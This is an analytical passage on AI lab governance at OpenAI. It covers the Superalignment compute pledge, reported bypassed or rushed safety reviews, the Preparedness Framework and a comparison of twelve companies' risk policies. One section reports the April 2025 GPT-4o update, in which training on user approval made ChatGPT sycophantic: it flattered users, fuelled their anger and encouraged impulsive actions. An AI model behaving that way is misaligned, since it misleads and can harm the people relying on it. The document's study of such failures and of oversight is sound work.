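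OpenAI's stock of chips was also growing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its total compute triples every year. If the capacity in the first year is C, then it is 3C in the second, 9C in the third and 27C in the fourth. A fixed amount of 0.2C then makes up this share of the total:

share in year *n* = 0.2C / (3ⁿ⁻¹ × C)

This gives 20 percent in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Here are the shares under each reading, along with the popular misreading in which OpenAI promised a fifth of everything it would ever own:

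| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over the four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of total compute, as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the original capacity, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| That amount once, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| That amount once, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

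(The last row assumes 1 percent of the original capacity in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the fourth.)

The largest interpretation of the pledge amounts to forty times as much compute as the smallest. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but even if compute only doubled each year, 20 percent of the original capacity would be 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year.

The last row also shows that delaying a promise like this one reduces the share of computing a lab must give up to keep it. To deliver that part of the pledge in the first year, OpenAI would have had to take 17 percent of its chips away from other uses. By the fourth year, the same amount of computing is 0.6 percent of the total. The four years run until July 2027, so under this reading OpenAI has not yet broken its promise.

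Executives turned down requests for compute that the team said it needed at the time. There were reasons to leave most of the compute until late, but they don't explain these refusals. The team planned to build an automated researcher first and scale it up afterwards, so its greatest need would have come towards the end. A team of 25 people would also have found it hard to make good use of a fifth of a large lab's chips straight away.

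### OpenAI's reply

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. Like others, they omitted the words "to date" from the commitment. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over a "multi-year period". It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it. Altman said the same on X. The passage in OpenAI's reply didn't state how much any team had received.

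The 2023 announcement supports part of this. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and in the more detailed of its two sentences about the compute, it promised the compute to a problem without naming a team. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably conclude that other groups were entitled to a share. The opening sentence is harder to read this way because OpenAI introduced the new team there and promised the compute "to this effort," which most readers took to mean the team's work.

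The reply is wrong to replace superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, because the 2023 announcement keeps the two apart. It describes the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias. If the 20 percent had covered all of that, OpenAI would have had little reason to announce it as part of a new effort on superintelligence. So the wording probably lets OpenAI count other teams' research on controlling superintelligence toward the 20 percent, but it does not let the company count ordinary product safety.

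Under the company-wide reading, OpenAI could fulfil the pledge through monitoring alone, without running any experiments on superintelligence. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate for its new monitoring. A day earlier, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training and shifted resources towards safety. If the overhead is 20 percent of the work that OpenAI monitors, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 units of compute, or a sixth. In the fourth year of the example above, the whole pledge in its smaller form (0.2C, delivered once) equals about 0.7 percent of that year's compute. OpenAI could use that much by monitoring less than a twentieth of its computing for a year.

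The monitoring may well be more useful than the pledge. Unlike the size of the pledge, the cost of monitoring also rises with the amount of work OpenAI monitors.

### The reported 1 to 2 percent

According to the trade publication Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in the spring of 2026 gave a more precise figure for the team's share of compute, reporting that it got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead at OpenAI who now runs Anthropic, a competitor. It is unclear whether the figure comes from those documents or from interviews, and some of its sources may also have spoken to Kahn.

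How far the team's compute fell short depends on how the promise is read. The team existed for about ten months. If OpenAI's compute was growing smoothly at a rate that triples it in a year, it averaged about 1.6 times its July 2023 level during that time. A fifth of the July 2023 capacity would then have been about 12 percent of the total, and the same fifth spread evenly over four years about 3 percent. If the team received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute at the time, it got at most a sixth of what it was due under the first reading, and between a third and two-thirds under the second. If the 1 to 2 percent refers to July 2023 capacity instead, the shortfall under the second reading is larger, because the team was due 5 percent of that capacity. The allocation was consistent with the promise only if OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the final year.

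If the New Yorker's figure counts chips, the old hardware adds to the shortfall, since older chips provide less compute. The hardware's age would be a weaker complaint under a strict reading of the pledge, because everything OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023 will be old by 2027.

Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That description is vague enough that an auditor would struggle to tell which projects it excludes.

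### A budget the team could not enforce

OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team compute, but the team had no way to enforce the promise. It was not a contract and did not entitle the team to a minimum number of chips. Executives could refuse the team's requests without explaining themselves to the board or to anyone outside the company. The board's Safety and Security Committee did not yet exist. After a refusal, the team could ask again, or its leaders could resign and complain in public. In the terms used earlier for decisions about models, the team had only an advisory role in setting its own budget.

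That makes the case good evidence against relying on announced budgets. OpenAI had described the problem as a possible cause of human extinction and had put its chief scientist in charge, yet the announced figure was almost no help in predicting what the team would receive. This is only one case, though, and the evidence comes from people's accounts rather than published records of who used which chips. The reports about Superalignment therefore deserve less weight than the failed audit in the earlier worked example, but they support the same conclusion.

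The Superalignment case does not count against delivered budgets as evidence of commitment. To keep a four-year pledge, OpenAI would have had to uphold it through sixteen quarterly reviews, with other teams wanting the same chips each time. If it had kept delivering the promised share, it would have made a real sacrifice repeatedly, when nobody outside was watching.

A committed lab might cut a programme because it has lost faith in the research, and the statement by Altman and Brockman fits that explanation fairly well. But such a lab could say that it had changed its mind and report where the compute had gone instead, whereas OpenAI told the senators that it was still keeping the original promise.

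OpenAI could have made a less impressive-looking pledge that outsiders could check, such as 5 percent of its current compute every quarter, with executives required to give the board a written reason for any shortfall. In the tripling example, this would come to 2C over four years. The advertised 20 percent comes to 0.8C if OpenAI delivers it every year and 0.2C if it delivers it once. The 5 percent pledge would therefore have given the team between 2.5 and 10 times as much compute, assuming OpenAI kept the team for all four years.

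## Safety reviews bypassed, compressed or overruled at OpenAI, 2022–2025

The Superalignment team did research and had no say over launches. Other groups reviewed OpenAI's models before release, and between 2022 and 2025 employees, directors and sometimes the company itself described reviews that had gone wrong. A company bypasses a review when it tests or releases a model before the reviewers have decided. It compresses a review when it gives the reviewers too little time or too few people to find much. It overrules a review when it goes ahead despite a concern the reviewers have raised.

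### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, so a model could reach the public through either company.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

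Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. OpenAI defended its safety record to the newspaper in general terms.

Microsoft bypassed the review, by its own account. The later approval meant less than an earlier one would have, because by then the safety board could refuse only by withdrawing the model from people already using it. A refusal would also have required Microsoft, which shared the board, to accept a ruling against its own test. The episode shows that company denials can be unreliable, since Microsoft had to check again to find out what it had run.

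Another dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This doesn't establish that the other two reached users without approval, or that Altman knew he was wrong. But only the directors had formal authority over him, and a false report of approval would have given them no reason to intervene.

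Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and writes that when Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he denied having said the model could skip the board.

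Musk's lawyer contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported, but Murati's testimony does not establish that. If she checked with OpenAI's lawyer before the launch, she may have sent the model to the safety board.

The trial did not settle who told the truth about safety reviews. Altman testified against Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), and the jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the suit was about OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, so the verdict is little evidence either way on the safety reviews. Musk also runs a competing lab, xAI, and had an interest in making OpenAI look careless.

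### The board fires Altman, and Altman returns

OpenAI's directors had more formal authority than any safety reviewer. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive, and nobody had the right to reverse its decision. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Toner and Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

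In December 2023, Toner told The Wall Street Journal that this decision was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a May 2024 podcast, she put more weight on safety, saying that Altman had often given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left them with almost no way of telling whether those processes worked. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports both this complaint and the one in its headline.

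These explanations are compatible. A director may think no particular product is dangerous and still conclude that she would never find out if one were. Toner also said Altman was the directors' main source of information about the company, which made it hard for them to check what he told them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gave Altman much of the real authority.

An outsider's story supports part of Toner's account. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he took his worries about the model to a board member who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it.

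OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then regained his board seat (Gerut, 2024).

Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited this review when journalists asked about Toner's podcast. He and Larry Summers, another new director, also wrote that WilmerHale had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

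This rebuttal doesn't settle Toner's complaint that she couldn't rely on what Altman told her about safety, which could be true even if every product was safe. The lawyers may have looked into the disputed GPT-4 approvals, but OpenAI published only a summary of their work, so outsiders cannot tell what they concluded.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Even Sutskever signed it. So did Murati, although she later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

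The day after the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had his lawyers draw up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff. He testified that he had wanted to keep recruiters from hiring them away, according to California Insider. By the end, Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who remained.

The directors kept all their formal rights throughout those five days, but they could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computers. A decision to stop something holds only if the people who dislike it would lose more by leaving than by accepting it, and Microsoft had ensured that staff would lose little by leaving. Outsiders judging whether a power is real should therefore check both whether it has been used and how its last use turned out.

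The case probably makes a safety team's veto look weaker than it is. Firing a popular chief executive provokes far more resistance than postponing a launch by a month, and few engineers would resign over a postponement. The directors also handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that they acted hastily and without warning key stakeholders, and Nadella complained that he could not get a straight answer from them. They might have prevailed if they had had evidence they could show the staff.

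### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was an early test of its December 2023 review policy. The policy left release decisions to executives but let the board reverse them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

That July, three people familiar with the launch told The Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressured to rush through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The tests took about a week.

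OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but admitted that the schedule had been squeezed and that the company was rethinking its approach. The two sides largely agree on how long the testing took but disagree on whether it was adequate.

The Wall Street Journal gave a slightly different figure in September 2024. It reported that safety staff had nine days and worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. The first results suggested the model was safe enough, but the newspaper's sources said a later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published assessment from August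 2024 put the model at the bottom of the "medium" band for persuasion, and the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models.

OpenAI also reported longer testing. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes giving more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. The August assessment dates their access from early March to late June. OpenAI launched the text version in mid-May and released the new voice features later, so these testers had about ten weeks before the first launch and did some of their work after it.

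Both accounts can be true, because outsiders had explored unfinished versions for weeks, while the staff had only days to run the formal tests. The outsiders' early work could expose general weaknesses, but the model changed while they were testing it, so someone still had to check the version OpenAI was about to release.

The Safety Advisory Group kept its right to recommend a delay, but its members would have had a week to gather evidence for one and would have had to persuade executives who had already planned the launch party. OpenAI did hold back the voice features, which suggests that a safety concern could still change what the company released, even when the date was fixed.

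### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the shorter schedules had become common at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, says the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called this "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles repeated the claim, but they all depend on the same eight people.

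OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to adversarially test GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent.

The *GPT-4 System Card*, however, describes a period in which OpenAI both tested and improved the model, so it would be unfair to treat those six months as time spent only on checking a finished product. A lab that updates a familiar model every few weeks should also need less time for each update than it needed for the first version. The tester quoted by City AM would answer that newer models are more capable and call for more caution.

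OpenAI told the Financial Times that its schedules were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a good way to speed up tests that somebody has already designed. A computer can put ten thousand questions about dangerous chemistry to a model overnight without necessarily missing anything a slower tester would have caught with the same questions. But White's discovery came from an expert's exploration, which is harder to speed up. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

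A simple model shows how much time matters, and how far money can replace it. Suppose one tester needs *m* days on average to stumble on a dangerous ability, and is equally likely to find it on any day, however long the search has already taken. With *n* testers working independently for *t* days, the chance that at least one finds it is

P = 1 − e^(−*nt*/*m*)

If *m* is 60, a single tester has a 95 percent chance of finding the ability in 180 days, but only an 8 percent chance in five days. Ten testers would raise the five-day figure to 57 percent, and 36 would bring it back to 95 percent. A lab could therefore make up for a short schedule by hiring many more testers. The Financial Times' sources said that resources had shrunk along with the time, which makes the complaint more serious. The calculation also favors the lab by assuming that 36 people can do in five days what one person does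 in six months. That assumption fails if a tester has to learn how a model behaves before knowing what to try.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, but had done so only to a limited extent and with older models. It added that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for the special training and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. If the versions are that similar, testing the earlier one does little harm, but outsiders would need both to check.

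Most of the OpenAI red-teamers whom Sherwood News interviewed thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process. But the interviews took place before the Financial Times report, and some of the testers were describing GPT-4, which had a long testing schedule.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

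A few days later, the company explained the mistake at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the models to give more highly rated ones. The rating combines several signals, such as the answer's correctness and safety. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

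As a hypothetical example of how that can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80 percent of the rating and users' scores the rest, the honest answer wins, 0.82 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to half, the flattering answer wins, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody asked for it.

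Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experts try the model by hand, and ran a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It was developing tests for deception and invented facts, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

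The update did well in automated tests, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy in these hands-on tests, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite a few experts' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The testers had an advisory role, and OpenAI has not said who overruled them. The case shows how the company treated expert doubts that conflicted with good metrics, though the testers were experienced model designers, so it was not strictly a case of executives overruling safety staff. It may not have involved the company's more formal safeguards at all. A few months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described the board's Safety and Security Committee as overseeing "major model releases", but the company considered this update too subtle to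 announce in advance.

The decision looks worse in hindsight. If testers say that something feels off before most updates, a company that held back an update each time would release very few. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often testers had said this before updates that turned out well. Still, OpenAI had a reason to distrust the numbers, because it was checking the result against users' approval, which had helped distort the training.

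OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or experts' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback. It also said it would publish the known limitations of even small updates.

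These rules widen the grounds for stopping a launch but do not give testers the power to stop one. OpenAI also did not say who would decide when the testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers. If the same people decide with the same launch date in mind, they may find reasons to discount the next vague warning too. The best evidence that the rules work would be OpenAI holding back an update that users liked.

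### Which failures a budget figure would reveal

An annual safety budget would have told outsiders little about most of these episodes. The table suggests which records would have told them more.

| Episode | What went wrong | Would a yearly budget show it? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft bypassed the review | No | The dates of approval and of first use |
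| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Altman reportedly misinformed the directors | No | The safety board's decisions, sent straight to the directors |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Staff had about a week for the formal tests | Probably not | The dates when leaders fixed the launch and when testing began |
| Testing schedules, 2025 | Testers reportedly had less time and fewer resources | Partly | Testing days and spending for each model |
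| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | No | The written objection and the reason for overriding it |

Funding matters most when a company gives a review too few resources, but even then a yearly total can hide the problem. Suppose a safety team of 40 people tests two models a year and has 26 weeks for each. If the company starts releasing 13 models a year, the same team has four weeks for each on an unchanged budget. The total can also hide overtime. Someone who works nine 20-hour days works 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary weeks, but the company may not pay any more in salary.

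A more detailed budget, listing spending by model and by type of test, could have shown an outsider that OpenAI was spending little on the special training it had promised, or that it had no launch test for sycophancy. A less detailed budget might have misled an outsider about sycophancy, because OpenAI could reasonably have counted its research on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users as safety spending. In April 2025, that research was not yet part of its process for deciding on launches.

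## Who may stop a release under the companies' written rules

After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI did not say who would decide the next time testers' impressions conflicted with good metrics. But for models that might cause severe harm, its Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, already set out who assesses a model, who gives advice and who decides. Eleven other companies have published comparable policies, so outsiders can compare who may stop a release, at least on paper.

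### A release decision at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and some powerful agents that only its own staff will use. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

Safety staff first run automated tests on the model. For each test, they have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which can conclude that the model has crossed the "High" threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

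If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

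"OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision on whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The SAG settles some questions about how dangerous a model is by itself. It decides which models the framework covers in doubtful cases, approves the threat models, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leadership decides how the company responds to the danger. The group's findings may still strongly influence that decision, since a chief executive who knows little biology would find it awkward to launch a model that the company's own experts had judged unsafe.

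Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. Leadership can decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a committee that could block a launch by failing to meet would never have to justify its decision. But the rule also lets leadership launch without waiting for a group that hasn't finished because it had only a week.

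As in 2023, leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which it may renew. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The company's reason for the short terms, to combine experience with fresh views, is sensible. But a chief executive who is tired of a member's objections can let the term run out instead of dismissing the member, and outsiders would find that much harder to recognise as retaliation.

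Under the same appendix, leadership is responsible for "resourcing" the framework, including extra work on safeguards. The SAG can recommend long-term investments, but it has no budget of its own. The person who can overrule the group therefore also decides who sits on it and how much money its staff have for collecting evidence. At least under these rules, the budget and the decision rights at OpenAI are not independent signs of commitment.

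If OpenAI's leadership overruled the SAG, employees could find out by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but not the SAG's recommendation. An outsider could therefore read a complete and honest report on a launch without learning that the SAG had opposed it.

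A chief executive who disagreed with the SAG about whether safeguards were sufficient could probably launch without breaking the policy. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the SAG assesses whether they do, but leadership makes all final decisions and may accept the remaining risk.

### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2026

Press coverage overstated the safety team's power under the first version of the framework. Despite its headline, SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reports that the board could overrule Altman. The safety team could only report and recommend, and this was still true in 2025.

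Much else changed between the two versions:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a "High" model |
| Condition for further development | Risk score of "high" or below after safeguards | Halt at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Testing | At least at every doubling of effective compute, including during training | Before each covered release, and earlier if forecasts justify it |
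| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Outside the framework |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| The SAG's reports | To leadership and the board at the same time | To leadership, with the SSC able to demand information |
| The board's power | To reverse decisions | To reverse decisions or order a different course |

Under the first version of OpenAI's rules (OpenAI, 2023), staff would run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards, and the company could release the model only if its second score was "medium" or lower. If an executive had released a model that still scored "high", anyone could have seen that this broke the policy.

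By 2025 OpenAI considered this method flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. The change is probably better science, because a safeguarded model may score low by refusing the test questions even though a determined user could get around the refusals. But the new condition is a judgement, which gives more discretion to whoever makes it.

The treatment of persuasion matters for the dispute over GPT-4o because, under the 2025 version, a finding that the model was too persuasive would not trigger the SAG's review. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

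Perhaps the most important change is who receives the SAG's reports. In 2023, in a passage Zvi quotes, OpenAI promised that the group would review all reports and "send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". The directors would have seen a warning without asking for it and without the chief executive summarising it first. The 2025 version doesn't repeat that promise, but it gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from leadership. The same revision slightly increased the board's formal powers, but directors can use them only if they learn that something is wrong. Toner complained that the old board got its information about safety from Altman.

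OpenAI also dropped its commitment to regular safety drills, saying it preferred to test its safeguards continuously. Those tests don't give anyone practice in stopping a launch, though they may be the better use of staff time.

The 2025 version added a provision that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public announcement is valuable because outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed. But the provision would still give a lab under pressure a permitted way to match a competitor's launch.

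By May 2026 OpenAI had also written its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The new framework left the SAG's and the chief executive's powers over releases unchanged.

The new document does cover more harms. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the bar in the Preparedness Framework. It also brings harmful manipulation back into a written policy, although OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand. For every model it approves, the company must write down why the risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

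It also makes the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which provides its models in the EU, responsible for overseeing the risks there. The company must present important changes to this framework to those directors and to the SSC, and publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. Presenting a change is weaker than needing approval for it, but it is more than the Preparedness Framework requires for its own revisions, on which the SAG makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The executives whom the Preparedness Framework is supposed to restrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the board steps in.

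Such rules do little to protect the people who do the work, as OpenAI's dissolution of its Preparedness team in August 2026 shows. The 2023 version of OpenAI's rules assigned the team to run tests and write reports. The 2025 appendix assigns duties to the SAG, leadership and the SSC, but none to the Preparedness team, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without changing anyone's formal rights.

### The board committee that can halt a release

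OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024, according to its later statement on its voluntary commitments. Altman was one of the first members, so he helped oversee decisions that were ultimately his own. When the company turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee that September, Altman left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

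The committee's power became firmer because OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed in October 2025, with conditions.

Under the Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee may require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

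The committee's power is the strongest written right to stop a release at OpenAI. The committee can use it without showing that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive cannot overrule it. OpenAI would also find this power harder to take back than anything in its own policies, because it accepted the terms to satisfy two officials who can go to court. That makes the arrangement closer than an ordinary company policy to a promise that has consequences if broken.

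At OpenAI, however, the strongest right to stop a release belongs to part-time directors rather than to the safety staff, who know the most about what is wrong with it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, and the appendix gives it no right to appeal to the committee if leadership rejects one. An objection might still reach Kolter through a private conversation or a question he thought to ask, but the written route goes through the executives.

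The committee is not publicly known to have used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may never have needed to intervene, or it may have intervened several times in private. Confidentiality about individual models is easy to defend, since a public halt could reveal a dangerous ability or a trade secret. The committee could still publish a yearly count of the releases it reviewed, delayed and changed without naming any of them. Until it does, outsiders can credit OpenAI for creating the power but can't tell whether the committee has used it.

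### How twelve companies compare

Stelling and colleagues, who work on risk management at the research group SaferAI, provide the most detailed comparison of such rules. They took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results. They gave a promise that a company "will" do something a higher score than a statement that it "may".

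The total has four equal parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A quarter of the governance part, or 6.25 percent of the total, depends on how a company makes decisions. The researchers divide this into four equal items, each worth about 1.6 percent of the total. They cover whether each risk has a named owner responsible for it, whether managers have a committee devoted to risk, whether the company has a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and whether it has procedures for escalating an incident.

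| Company | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go protocol | Escalation | All governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 18% |
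| Amazon | 25% | 10% | 75% | 25% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

The companies do best on the go/no-go protocol, where ten of the twelve score at least 50 percent. Companies earn points on this item for stating clearly who decides and on what basis, so a company could score high without giving its safety staff any say. OpenAI earns 75 percent with a rule that lets the chief executive overrule the safety group, and Anthropic earns the same with a rule that leaves the decision to its chief executive and a risk officer.

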